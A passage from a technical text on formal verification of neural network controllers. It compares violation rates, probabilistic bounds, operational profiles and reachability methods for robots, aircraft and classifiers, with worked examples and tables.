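3. It creates a property that forbids the action in this box.
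4. If the list already contains a similar property for the same action, CROP merges the two into one, with a box that encloses both.

Two properties count as different if, on at least one input, their intervals are more than 0.1 apart and one of them lies in a danger zone such as [0, 0.09]. A wall on the left and a wall on the right therefore give separate properties. CROP then estimates the violation rates by sampling and subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward.

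CROP derives its properties from collisions, so nobody has to foresee the dangerous situations or measure a safe distance. The properties also describe situations that the robot actually reaches. But CROP forbids only the last action before the collision, and the mistake may have come earlier. If the robot was already too close to a wall to avoid it, every other action would have been just as bad.

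The boxes also depend on choices that have little to do with danger. They extend towards smaller values on every input. This makes sense for distance readings, since a closer obstacle is at least as dangerous, but that reason doesn't apply to the input that gives the target's direction.

Merging two boxes increases coverage by adding inputs that were in neither. Suppose an existing box spans [0.05, 0.10] on each of five inputs and a new one spans [0.02, 0.07]. The enclosing box spans [0.02, 0.10] on each, and 81 per cent of its volume belongs to neither original. One merged box shown by Marzari and colleagues covers about one part in 18,000 of the possible distance readings, far more than their hand-written example. However, if the network seldom chooses the forbidden action in the added part, the violation rate falls even though the network has not improved.

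A score based on such a list is unsuitable for comparing controllers. CROP empties the list at the start of each episode to keep it from growing too long, so the violation rates from two episodes refer to different properties. Two controllers would also collide in different places and therefore collect different lists. A controller that never collided would have no properties and so no score. To compare controllers, an engineer would have to collect properties from many runs, fix the list and then test every controller on it.

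### Ranked levels of unsafe output

Unlike CROP, which changes which inputs the properties cover, Abstract DNN-Verification changes what counts as a violation. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) propose it in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, where they argue that a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" treats a slightly worse action like a disastrous one. Their method adds at least one level between the two verdicts. The analyst specifies a set of safe outputs and a larger set that also includes tolerable ones. A region is "abstract safe" if the verifier can prove that the network's output is always in the larger set, but not that it is always in the smaller one.

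Marzari and colleagues use a toy network that has three inputs and five outputs and chooses the output with the highest value. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unacceptable. The verifier computes a range for each output and lists all the outputs that could be the highest. On one box the list contains only 2 and 5, so the box is safe. When the interval of the third input is widened from [0.8, 1] to [0, 1], the list becomes 1, 2, 3 and 5. An ordinary verifier would now have to split the box, but the ranked version has already proved that the network never chooses output 4 in the wider box. A closer search found that the network chooses output 1 in a small part of it.

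They also tested a simulated robot that has to follow a person without colliding. In one situation the person walks towards the robot, which should back away. They altered the camera image in three ways, adding a bright patch, slight noise or a patch with some black pixels. The network failed the strict requirement under all three, so a yes/no check would have rated them alike. Under the relaxed requirement, only the black pixels led to unsafe behaviour.

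Whether a tolerable action deserves the name depends on the analyst, as the paper acknowledges. The speed limits for this experiment, which Marzari lists in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, his doctoral thesis, show how much room there is. In another situation the person approaches from behind, and the robot should turn. The strict level requires a turning rate of at least 0.1. The relaxed level accepts any turning rate, including none, as long as the robot does not reverse at a speed above 0.4. A robot that failed to turn would therefore still be "abstract safe". (In the experiment the network met the strict level in this situation, so the loose limit made no difference.)

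A test on an image classifier shows how strongly the tolerance affects the result. The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. For each of 50 images, the verifier had 100 seconds to check all changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale per pixel.

| Tolerated confusions | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
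| Within four groups, such as mammals or land vehicles | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Among animals or among vehicles | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

Properties with coarser groups are easier to prove, so verification timed out on fewer images, although the problem is still NP-complete in the worst case. The number of acceptable results for the same classifier rises from 27 to 45 out of 50, but publishing only the 90 per cent would leave out why it is so high. The groups are also debatable, since this scheme counts horses as both mammals and land vehicles and so tolerates confusing a horse with a car.

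Marzari and colleagues report verdicts, but the same levels can be applied to volumes. An engineer can compute the safe rate twice, once with the strict postcondition and once with the relaxed one. If the results are 90 and 97 per cent, with nothing undecided, the network's action is tolerable on 7 per cent of the precondition and unacceptable on 3 per cent. Publishing both rates avoids having to decide how many tolerable actions are as bad as one unacceptable action.

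### A single score or a table

A single score is most useful when there are many controllers to compare. A training run can produce hundreds of snapshots of a network, which is too many to read a table for each. Automatic selection also needs a ranking, and a table often doesn't provide one because one network is better on some properties and worse on others. Someone then has to weigh the properties against each other. If engineers fix a formula in advance, the weighting is explicit and the same for every controller.

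The 2022 results for the five navigation properties show what a single score leaves out. Marzari and colleagues trained the robot in three ways. In "transfer" training, it practised in two easier rooms before the final one, and they froze one layer of the network after each. "End-to-end" training used only the final room. "Fine-tuning" used all three rooms but froze no layers. The table gives violation rates in per cent, averaged over several trained networks.

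| Obstacles near | Transfer | End-to-end | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.7 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Right | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Left and front | 5.2 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| Right and front | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Left and right | 7.5 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Mean | 6.86 | 10.44 | 9.42 |

Transfer has the best mean and the lowest violation rate on four of the five properties, so the case for it is strong. On the fifth property, with obstacles on the right and in front, it has the highest rate of the three methods, although the difference from end-to-end training is within the spread between networks. More strikingly, its rate there is almost twice its rate in the mirror-image situation on the left. An engineer who saw only the mean would not know that the robot handles obstacles on its right less well, and would have no reason to add such situations to its training.

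Readers can also use the table to compare the mean with a pooled violation rate. Fine-tuning beats end-to-end training by about one point in the mean. If "in front" restricts five more readings to values below 0.25, the preconditions of the third and fourth properties are about a thousand times smaller than those of the first two, and that of the fifth is smaller still. The pooled rate then depends almost entirely on the first two rows. It is about 6.0 per cent for transfer, 10.7 for end-to-end training and 10.4 for fine-tuning, so the advantage of fine-tuning over end-to-end training nearly disappears.

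To do this without guessing, readers need the table to list the exact intervals of each precondition, which also give its volume and the coverage C. The table needs a separate row for the joint rate because readers cannot calculate it from the individual rates when preconditions overlap. If a report has room for only one more number, the minimum rate is a good choice because it does not let a high rate on one property make up for a low rate on another.

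## Share of inputs and probability of an unsafe decision

A violation rate of 1 per cent means that the network breaks the rule in 1 per cent of the input volume. A robot does not encounter every part of that volume equally often, so the network may break the rule in more or fewer than one in every hundred decisions.

Published papers disagree about how the share of inputs relates to the probability of an unsafe decision. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues wrote that their rates "do not measure the true probability of a property violation", because some inputs are more likely than others, but that the rates usually give an upper or a lower bound on it. In 2021 Corsi and colleagues called the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure and no longer mentioned a lower bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues,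 2021) also called it an upper bound, for a surgical robot.

### The evidence for an upper bound

The 2021 claim rests on two plots for CartPole, a pole-balancing task. One shows the states that occurred in 10,000 episodes, and the other shows the inputs on which the network violates a safety property. These inputs lie in regions of the state space that the policy rarely reaches.

Pore and colleagues drew similar plots for a simulated robotic arm that reaches for a tumour and lifts the fat tissue covering it. They recorded 1,000 episodes and plotted the position of the arm's tip along one axis against its distance from the target. The visited states lie roughly along a line. Most violations occur at positions between 0 and 0.2 and distances between 0.5 and 0.8 on the network's scale, and the arm rarely enters those states.

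A plausible reason for this pattern is that reinforcement learning adjusts a network on the inputs it receives in training, so mistakes are more likely to remain on inputs that are rare there. In the aircraft test of Corsi and colleagues, the estimated collision share was below the violation rate for all six networks, which also fits the claim.

But the plots show individual networks in two simulated tasks, and the pattern can reverse. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues noticed that, late in training, their navigation robot learned shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles, and so behaved less safely. A policy that earns more reward near obstacles will encounter inputs near obstacles more often.

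The CartPole plot also combines two probabilities. A property applies only to inputs inside its precondition. Let q be the share of all decisions where the input lies in the precondition, and P the probability that such a decision violates the property. The share of all decisions that violate the property is qP. A good CartPole policy seldom lets the pole lean far, so q is small for a property about leaning poles, and violations look rare on the plot even if P is large. With q = 0.1 per cent and P = 60 per cent, the network violates the property in 0.06 per cent of all decisions. A violation rate of 5 per cent would be far above 0.06 per cent and far below P.

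Corsi and colleagues also conclude from the same plot that ordinary tests would probably miss these violations, which might then appear in deployment. This warning is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the upper bound. It matters most if the robot meets different inputs in deployment than in simulation, and then the simulation plot no longer supports the bound.

### When volume equals probability

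Let p be the probability density of the inputs that the policy meets inside the precondition X, and let V be the set of violating inputs. The probability that a decision breaks the rule is

P = ∫_V p(x) dx.

The violation rate is the same integral with the uniform density u = 1/|X| in place of p:

VR = ∫_V u dx = |V| / |X|.

The two are therefore equal for every possible set of violations only if the inputs are uniformly distributed over the precondition.

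Suppose a warehouse robot has a rule that applies when a shelf on its right is at most 0.5 m away, and the network violates it only at distances between 0.200 and 0.205 m. That band is 1 per cent of the interval, so the violation rate is 1 per cent. If the robot's route keeps it about 0.2 m from the shelves, 30 per cent of the readings could fall in the band, which would make the probability of a violation 30 per cent. On a route where only one reading in 10,000 falls there, the probability would be 0.01 per cent, even though the network and its violation rate are the same.

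In general, P equals the violation rate multiplied by the average of p(x)/u over the violating inputs. The average is 30 on the first route and 0.01 on the second. The violation rate is an upper bound on P exactly when this average is at most 1, meaning that violating inputs occur no more often than under uniform sampling. This can be true of a particular robot, but verification doesn't show whether it is.

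A bound that always holds uses the largest ratio instead of the average. If p(x)/u is at most M everywhere on V, then

P ≤ M × VR.

The result follows from integrating p(x) ≤ Mu over V. On the first route, if the readings are spread evenly within the band, M is 30 and the bound is exact. If some inputs are undecided, the engineer can replace VR with 1 − s, where s is the proved safe rate, and take M over all inputs not proved safe.

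The bound is only as good as the engineer's knowledge of M. The ratio averages 1 over the whole precondition, so its largest value there is never below 1. To get a limit below the violation rate, the engineer therefore needs evidence about the violating inputs specifically. M may also be infinite, because the drone's readings in open space all fall on a single point, which has zero volume.

If a sound verifier proves the property on the whole precondition, none of this matters. P is then 0 under every distribution.

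### Volume with many inputs

The ratio M can be very large when a network has many inputs. Suppose the wheeled robot's network, which takes eleven laser distances and a target heading, fails whenever all twelve inputs are in the lower half of their ranges. The failure region spans half the range of every input but fills only 0.5¹², or 0.024 per cent, of the box. A uniform sample of 11,800 points would hit it about three times.

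In a narrow corridor, all eleven distances might be in the lower half of their ranges most of the time. If the target were also on the side covered by the failure region, nearly every input would fall in that region. For inputs spread evenly over the region, M is 2¹², or 4,096, and the bound is 100 per cent.

The table shows how quickly such regions shrink.

| Number of inputs | Region spanning half of each range | Region spanning 90% of each range |
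|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 12 | 0.024% | 28% |
| 22 | 0.000024% | 9.8% |
| 51 | less than 10⁻¹³ % | 0.46% |

The share of the volume that a failure region fills depends on how many inputs limit the region. If a network with 51 inputs fails whenever two particular readings are in their lower halves, whatever the other 49 are, the failures still fill 25 per cent of the volume.

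Bell-shaped distributions have a similar effect. If an input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one tenth of its range, its peak density is about 4 times the uniform density. For five such independent inputs the ratio at the peak is about 1,000, and for twelve it is about 16 million. If violations can lie near the peak, the density-ratio bound for twelve inputs guarantees a probability of an unsafe decision below 1 per cent only when the violation rate is below about one in 1.6 billion.

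A box can also consist largely of readings that cannot occur. In an empty rectangular room, the room's length and width, the robot's two coordinates and its heading determine all eleven laser distances. With only these five numbers free to vary, the possible readings form a five-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the eleven-dimensional box. Furniture and sensor noise add more possible readings, but in most of the box, neighbouring beams still jump between near and far without any pattern.

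The problem is clearer for the surgical robot, whose network receives the position of the arm's tip, the position of the target, and the distance between them. The two positions determine the distance, so if all these inputs vary independently, the distance doesn't match the positions at almost every point in the box. The problem is milder in CartPole. The 2020 properties allow cart positions up to 2.88 units from the centre, but an episode ends at 2.4, so one sixth of each precondition covers positions where the policy never has to act.

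Impossible readings can raise or lower the violation rate. Suppose only 1 per cent of a precondition is physically possible, and the network breaks the rule on half of that. The violation rate is then 0.5 per cent if the network obeys the rule on all the impossible readings, and 99.5 per cent if it breaks the rule on all of them. Training has little influence on which of these happens, because it never includes such readings.

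Engineers can report these inputs separately but should not discard them, because a dirty or broken sensor can produce readings that don't match any possible room. For the surgical robot, sampling the two positions and calculating the distance from them gives a violation rate over consistent inputs only.

### Weighting regions by probability

A proof about a box holds however often its inputs occur. An engineer can therefore keep the proofs and add up the probabilities of the boxes instead of their volumes, as the tool of Boetius and colleagues does. If S₁, …, Sₙ are non-overlapping boxes proved safe and U₁, …, Uₘ are non-overlapping boxes proved violating, then

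P(S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) ≤ probability of a safe decision ≤ 1 − (P(U₁) + … + P(Uₘ)).

The gap between the two limits is the undecided probability. For independent normal inputs, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within the box's range for that input, which are calculated with the normal cumulative distribution function.

In the unit-square example, an output is unsafe if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the violation rate is 12.5 per cent. If both inputs are normal with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.05, their sum exceeds 1.5 with a probability of 0.23 per cent. If both means rise to 0.8, the probability rises to 92 per cent. The table uses means of 0.65 and the same boxes as before.

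| Side of the smallest boxes | Measure | Proved safe | Proved violating | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Volume | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | Probability | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | Volume | 81.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | Probability | 95.5% | 0.05% | 4.4% |

The first round proves three quarters of the volume safe, but the inputs almost never fall in that part. A program given the input distribution can save work by first splitting the boxes where inputs are likely to fall.

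The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* does this for normally distributed inputs with a known mean and covariance (the covariance describes how widely the inputs vary and how they vary together). A probabilistic hull is a box whose probability is easy to compute. If the inputs are correlated, the method turns the boxes to line up with the distribution. It starts with one box that contains nearly all the probability, for instance more than 99.999 per cent, and repeats these steps:

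1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on points sampled from it. If both safe and unsafe points turn up, sample more and favour those whose outputs are close to the safety limit.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points, which cuts the box roughly along the border between safe and unsafe inputs.
4. Check each new box with CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds.
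5. Add the probabilities of the safe and violating boxes to their totals and return the rest to the undecided list.

The samples affect only where the cuts go. An unlucky sample makes the program slower but does not invalidate the interval, because CROWN has checked every box that counts toward it.

ProbStar, an earlier tool, carries sets through the network instead of cutting the input space into boxes. It builds on star sets, which *NNV3* (2026) defines as all points

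x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is a fixed anchor, v₁, …, vₘ are fixed directions, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A probabilistic star also gives the coefficients a probability distribution. In the unit-square example, the anchor is (0.65, 0.65), the directions are (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05), and α₁ and α₂ are standard normal variables. Where the ReLU is active, the output is 0.3 + 0.05α₁ + 0.05α₂, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when α₁ + α₂ > 4. The probability of this is again 0.23 per cent, and here the star finds it without any boxes.

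In a larger network, every ReLU that is active on only part of a star splits it in two, so the number of stars can grow very quickly. To limit this, ProbStar drops stars with very small probabilities, which leaves some probability undecided. ProbStar also works only for ReLU networks, whereas the hull method can handle other activation functions.

The paper on the hull method compared the two tools on nine ACAS Xu networks and on two controllers that land a simulated rocket. Each rocket controller has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units, and the rules require it to counteract a tilt. The table gives the undecided probability in percentage points and the running time with parallel computing, for the cases with the smallest and largest undecided probability under the hull method.

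| Test | Hull method | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network 1-6 | 1.5 points, 47 s | 6.3 points, 316 s |
| ACAS Xu network 3-7 | 7.6 points, 386 s | 8.6 points, 465 s |
| Rocket controller 1, left tilt | 7.9 points, 13 s | 35.7 points, 117 s |
| Rocket controller 0, right tilt | 65.2 points, 34 s | 71.5 points, 141 s |

The hull method had the smaller gap in every test, but its advantage varied. Its largest relative improvement on ACAS Xu was on network 1-6, the same network the researchers used to tune the method's settings. The running times partly reflect hardware, since the hull method ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar ran on ordinary processor cores. The 65-point gap on the rocket controller is too wide to be useful.

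ProbStar was better at finding unsafe probability. Its upper limit on safety was lower than the hull method's on eight of the nine ACAS Xu networks and equal on the ninth. An engineer who trusts both tools can combine the tighter limits. For network 1-6, the hull method puts the probability of a safe decision between 98.5 and 100 per cent, and ProbStar puts it between 93.4 and 99.7. Together they give 98.5 to 99.7 per cent. (These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for the second ACAS Xu property. The paper calls its rule P2, but describes it as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, not as the worst.)

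### Operational profiles

Both tools take the distribution as given. In software engineering, an operational profile describes how often each input will occur in use. Engineers have long tested conventional software on inputs drawn from such profiles, and industry standards support the practice. But Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, knew of only two earlier works that explicitly tested machine-learning components this way. They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so an engineer can show that the probability of failure is below a nonzero threshold.

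Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate this probability for networks that sort inputs into classes. They divide the input space into m small cells and compute

λ = Op₁λ₁ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where λᵢ is the failure rate inside cell i and Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in that cell. They estimate the λᵢ by running the network on random points. A verifier could supply a cautious value instead, namely the share of the cell that it cannot prove correct. The safe rate then still has a use, cell by cell, and the profile supplies the weights.

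Kernel density estimation gives the weights by placing a small smooth bump on every recorded input and adding up the bumps. The final result comes with an upper confidence limit.

Their results show that unweighted averages can be too low or too high. On a test problem with two inputs and 62,500 cells, the average failure rate over all cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49 per cent, because the network made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most frequent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the unweighted average over the 170,000 most frequent cells was 10.7 per cent and the weighted average was 3.7 per cent. The first result is a measured case where equal weights underestimate the failure probability, although both networks are classifiers rather than control policies.

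The comparison between the two averages is more reliable than their absolute values because both use the same cell failure rates. On the two-input problem, the ordinary test error was 1.8 per cent, well above both averages, possibly because Zhao and colleagues have no correct label for cells without data and use the network's majority answer there. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as correct.

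For a control policy with a written safety property this difficulty disappears, because the postcondition decides whether an output is acceptable and nobody has to label anything. The other difficulties remain:

- The recorded inputs must represent actual use. Training data often do not, because developers collect similar amounts for every situation.
- The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For images, Zhao and colleagues compressed the data to 8 or 16 dimensions and examined only the most frequent cells.
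- Within a cell, they assume that all inputs are equally likely. This is the assumption behind the violation rate again, but over a much smaller region.
- The profile can change after deployment, for instance when a robot moves to another building.

An engineer with enough recorded inputs can skip the density estimate, run the network on those that fall in the precondition, and count the violations. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error in the estimated violation rate, but only if the inputs are independent. Consecutive readings from one journey are nearly identical, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent readings. The engineer can also count the recorded inputs that fall outside the verified regions. Their share estimates an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the inputs show where more verification would be worthwhile.

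### When the distribution is uncertain

For cases where engineers know only the mean and covariance of the inputs, Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, considers every distribution with that mean and covariance. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. The loss is positive when the network violates the safety property and at most 0 otherwise. If the violation probability were greater than ε, every case in the worst fraction would have a positive loss, so the CVaR would be positive. A CVaR of at most 0 therefore implies a violation probability of at most ε. The worst-case CVaR is the highest CVaR over all the distributions considered, so if it is at most 0, this bound holds for every one of them.

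The guarantee requires a much larger safety margin than a normal distribution would. With five inputs and ε = 1 per cent, the region of inputs extends about 22 standard deviations from the mean, whereas 3.9 would be enough to contain 99 per cent of the probability if the inputs were normally distributed. The computation also becomes demanding as networks grow. Kishida tested a controller with three hidden units and a digit classifier with 32.

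The classifier test shows that the shape of the input distribution matters. Kishida generated inputs from six distributions, all with the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6. The network classified every uniform and normal input correctly, so a tool that assumed normal inputs would have found no errors. But the network correctly classified only 94.3 per cent of the inputs from Student's t-distribution, where extreme values are more common.

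The methods differ mainly in what the engineer has to know:

| Method | Required knowledge of the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Edges of the precondition | Share of volume |
| Density-ratio bound | Largest ratio to the uniform density on violating inputs | Upper limit on the probability |
| Operational profile | Representative recorded inputs | Estimate with a confidence limit |
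| Hull method, ProbStar | Normal distribution with known mean and covariance | Interval for the probability |
| Worst-case CVaR | Mean and covariance | Limit for all distributions that share them |

The violation rate still has defenders mainly because it requires the least data. Before deployment there may be no recorded inputs. Simulated episodes are a poor substitute if the simulation differs from the workplace, and they contain few examples of rare situations. Pore and colleagues argue that rare violations are worth searching for because a single one could be fatal in surgery. Rare violations also matter if an attacker can choose the inputs, because how often those inputs usually occur is then irrelevant.

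Uniform volume also makes policies easier to compare. A policy's actions affect which inputs it receives next, so two policies in the same building have different operational distributions, and recordings from one do not represent the other's inputs. The violation rate uses the same inputs and weights for both, which avoids favouring the policy that produced the recordings, although the weights are still not neutral.

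Engineers can start with volume and switch to probability later if they store the verified boxes along with the safe rate. Once the robot has been in use, they can add up the probabilities of the same boxes under a measured profile, without repeating any proofs.

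## From single decisions to whole episodes

The safe rate and the probability of an unsafe decision both describe a single decision. Accidents usually follow a series of decisions, each of which affects the inputs the policy receives next. Marzari and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

### Small risks over many steps

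Suppose a policy makes an unsafe decision in 0.1 per cent of its steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in n steps would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the risk per step. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63 per cent. The risk p must refer to all steps, including those where the property does not apply. In the CartPole example of the previous section, the network violated the property in 0.06 per cent of all decisions, which would give 45 per cent over 1,000 steps.

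Consecutive inputs in a real episode are nearly identical, so steps are not independent and unsafe decisions tend to come in runs. If each run lasted 20 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain 0.05 runs on average, so only about 5 per cent of episodes would have any unsafe decision. At the extreme, a policy could be unsafe at every step of one episode in 1,000 and never in the others.

Dependence can also raise the share of affected episodes. A robot that passes the same doorway once per episode, and always makes exactly one unsafe decision there, is unsafe in 0.1 per cent of its steps but in 100 per cent of its episodes. Without independence, the average risk per step gives only these limits:

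p ≤ share of episodes with an unsafe decision ≤ min(1, np).

The risk per step may also change during an episode. A decision that breaks no rule can still bring the robot slightly closer to an obstacle, where the policy has had less practice. If the risk is 0.1 per cent in each of the first 500 steps and 1 per cent in each of the next 500, the chance of at least one unsafe decision is 99.6 per cent, even if the steps are independent. An engineer who measured the risk only near the start would have predicted 63 per cent.

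### Two carts and a wall

An unsafe decision is also different from an accident. Two invented policies for a cart driving towards a wall on a straight track illustrate the difference. Each policy receives the distance d to the wall, up to 5 m, and the speed v, up to 2 m/s, and either accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². Braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so a cart at top speed needs 2 m to stop. The only safety property requires the policy to brake when the wall is closer than 1 m.

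The early-braking policy accelerates when the wall is more than 3.5 m away, brakes between 3.5 m and 1 m, and accelerates again below 1 m. It violates the property on every input in the precondition, so its safe rate is 0. But a cart that starts more than 3.5 m from the wall always stops at least 1.5 m short of it, and never reaches the inputs where the policy is wrong.

The late-braking policy accelerates until the wall is 1 m away and then brakes. It satisfies the property everywhere, so its safe rate is 100 per cent. A cart that starts at rest 5 m from the wall reaches top speed after 2 m, begins to brake 1 m from the wall, and hits it at about 1.4 m/s. The collision becomes unavoidable 2 m from the wall, a metre before the property applies.

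The property does not include the cart's speed. An engineer could correct this for the cart because braking distance has a simple formula. For a drone with twelve state variables, it is much harder to specify the states in which a collision becomes unavoidable.

### The share of safe starting states

The episode-level counterpart of the safe rate counts starting states instead of decisions. Let X₀ be the set of states in which an episode may start, and G the part of it from which a verifier has proved that no trajectory reaches an unsafe state within T steps. The certified share, measured by volume, is

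|G| / |X₀|.

A starting state outside G may be unsafe or merely undecided, as with the safe rate.

The true share of safe starting states is easy to calculate for the carts. In the table, an episode can start at any distance up to 5 m and any speed up to 2 m/s, and it has no time limit.

| Policy | Safe rate on the property | Starting states that never lead to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Early braking | 0% | 66.7% |
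| Late braking | 100% | 18.9% |
| Always braking | 100% | 86.7% |

The late-braking policy has a higher safe rate but a much lower share of safe starts. No policy can have a share of safe starts above 86.7 per cent, because in the other 13.3 per cent of states the wall is closer than the braking distance. The maximal safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. Its share of all states is the upper limit for any policy, and knowing this limit makes the certified share easier to judge.

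A cart that always brakes reaches the limit but never completes its task. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) therefore defines its certified region as the set of starting states from which the system provably stays safe and ends in a goal region.

Computing the safe rate requires only the network and the property. The certified share also requires a model of the environment that gives the next state for every state and action. If the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real machine.

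### Closed-loop reachability

To prove that a set of starting states is safe, a program can compute every state that the policy and its environment could reach together:

1. Start with a box of starting states.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the actions that the policy can take in the box.
3. Apply the environment model to all these states and actions, and enclose the results in a new box.
4. Check whether the new box contains an unsafe state. If it does, split the starting box and try again.
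5. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new box, until T steps are complete.

If no box along the way contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from the starting box is safe for T steps.

The boxes are usually larger than the true sets of reachable states, and the excess grows with the number of steps. Suppose an object is at position x on a line, and the policy moves it by −x/2 at each step, which halves its distance from 0. Positions beyond 2 on either side are unsafe. From the starting interval [−1, 1], the possible moves are [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5] after one step, but the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. This is the dependency problem again, since the calculation combines position 1 with a move of +0.5, which the policy makes only at position −1.

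A second step gives [−2.25, 2.25], and the proof fails. After ten steps the interval extends about 58 on each side of the centre, though the object is actually within 0.001 of it.

Splitting only delays the failure. The piece [0.8, 1] leads to [0.3, 0.6], which is far from the unsafe positions, but each piece still becomes 1.5 times wider at every step. Carrying formulas across several steps works better, as it does across the layers of a network. After two steps the position is x/4, which gives the exact range. With a real network the formulas are only linear bounds, and computing them over many steps takes more time and memory.

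Nath and colleagues bounded all 100 steps of a trajectory in one calculation, but the method worked only with small networks. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 units, the computed sets became far too large, while the simulated trajectories stayed close together. They therefore let a large network propose a path and trained a small one, with two hidden layers of 8 units, to follow it. The proof covers only the small network on one fixed path. Computing it took about 36 minutes for a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables, with the starting set split into four parts.

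To certify a large set of starting states, they divided it into a grid, proposed a path from the centre of each cell and marked each cell as proved or not. The share of proved cells measures the certified volume of starting states. The proof assumes known equations of motion and bounded disturbances. In some experiments they replaced the equations with a network trained on two million recorded transitions, so the proof in those cases applies to the network's predictions.

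Simulation alone was a poor way to find rare collisions. In one scenario, a million simulated runs produced only seven collisions. The computed set overlapped the obstacle, which showed a possible collision without any simulation. An overlap doesn't prove that a collision can happen, though, because the set may include states that the robot never reaches.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the failure states and works backwards in time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, negative inside the failure region. The method gives every state a value, the smallest l(x) on the worst trajectory that starts there. In steps of time, the rule is

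V(x, t) = min( l(x), the lowest V(x′, t + 1) over all possible next states x′ ),

with V = l at the end of the period. States with a positive value are safe. The program stores one number for each point of a grid, so it does not have to enclose a curved set in a box at every step. Like any grid, this one becomes too large when a system has many state variables.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied this method to robots that misjudge their own position. They fixed the policy and let the estimation error take its worst value within given limits at every moment. In one test, a rover drove at 1 m/s near a round obstacle, with errors of up to 0.5 m in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. They compared the volume of unsafe states with the result of NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets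 step by step. Dividing these volumes by that of the whole state space gives the certified shares.

| Time horizon | Certified share, Hamilton–Jacobi | Certified share, NNV 2.0 | Ratio of unsafe volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 97.8% | 95.9% | 1.86 |
| 1.5 s | 95.4% | 87.1% | 2.79 |
| 2.5 s | 90.8% | 70.9% | 3.17 |

Both shares fall with time, partly because the rover can reach the obstacle from farther away in 2.5 seconds than in 0.5. The growing ratio comes from the propagation. A certified share is therefore meaningless without its horizon, and comparing two policies requires the same horizon and the same tool. Lin and colleagues describe their volume as proved for known equations of motion and bounded errors. The result also depends on how accurate the numerical solution is between the 100 grid points along each axis.

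Another test simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state, and many states that can lead to a collision appeared safe. More runs would hardly have helped, since the estimates had settled after 1,000. The simulations probably missed the danger because a dangerous sequence of errors pushes the rover in the same direction at every step, which independent random errors almost never do. If real errors are also random and independent, the worst-case analysis overstates the danger. But a camera that misreads the same shadow for several seconds makes this kind of persistent error.

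The limits on the error are also an assumption, and even rare violations can become likely over an episode. Lin and colleagues also studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using position estimates from camera images. They proved it safe for 20 seconds from its starting state, assuming the errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68 per cent of those in a test set. If the aircraft processed ten images a second and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 errors exceeded the limits would be about 47 per cent. The proof would then no longer apply, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

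### Bounds on the probability of failure

When hardware fails at random, a worst-case analysis can classify almost every starting state as unsafe. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) instead computed upper bounds on the probability of failure. They trained networks with three layers of 64 units to balance a pendulum and the CartPole pole. In their model, the environment is known and deterministic, and the only fault is that the machine executes an action twice with probability 0.2.

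Their program, MOSAIC, turns this infinite set of states into a finite model:

1. It divides the starting states into boxes and splits each box until the policy takes a single action throughout each part.
2. It uses interval arithmetic to compute where each part moves with the fault and without it.
3. It repeats this for the new boxes up to the time horizon, and stops early at any box that contains a failure state.
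4. A standard model checker then calculates the highest probability of reaching a failure from each starting box.

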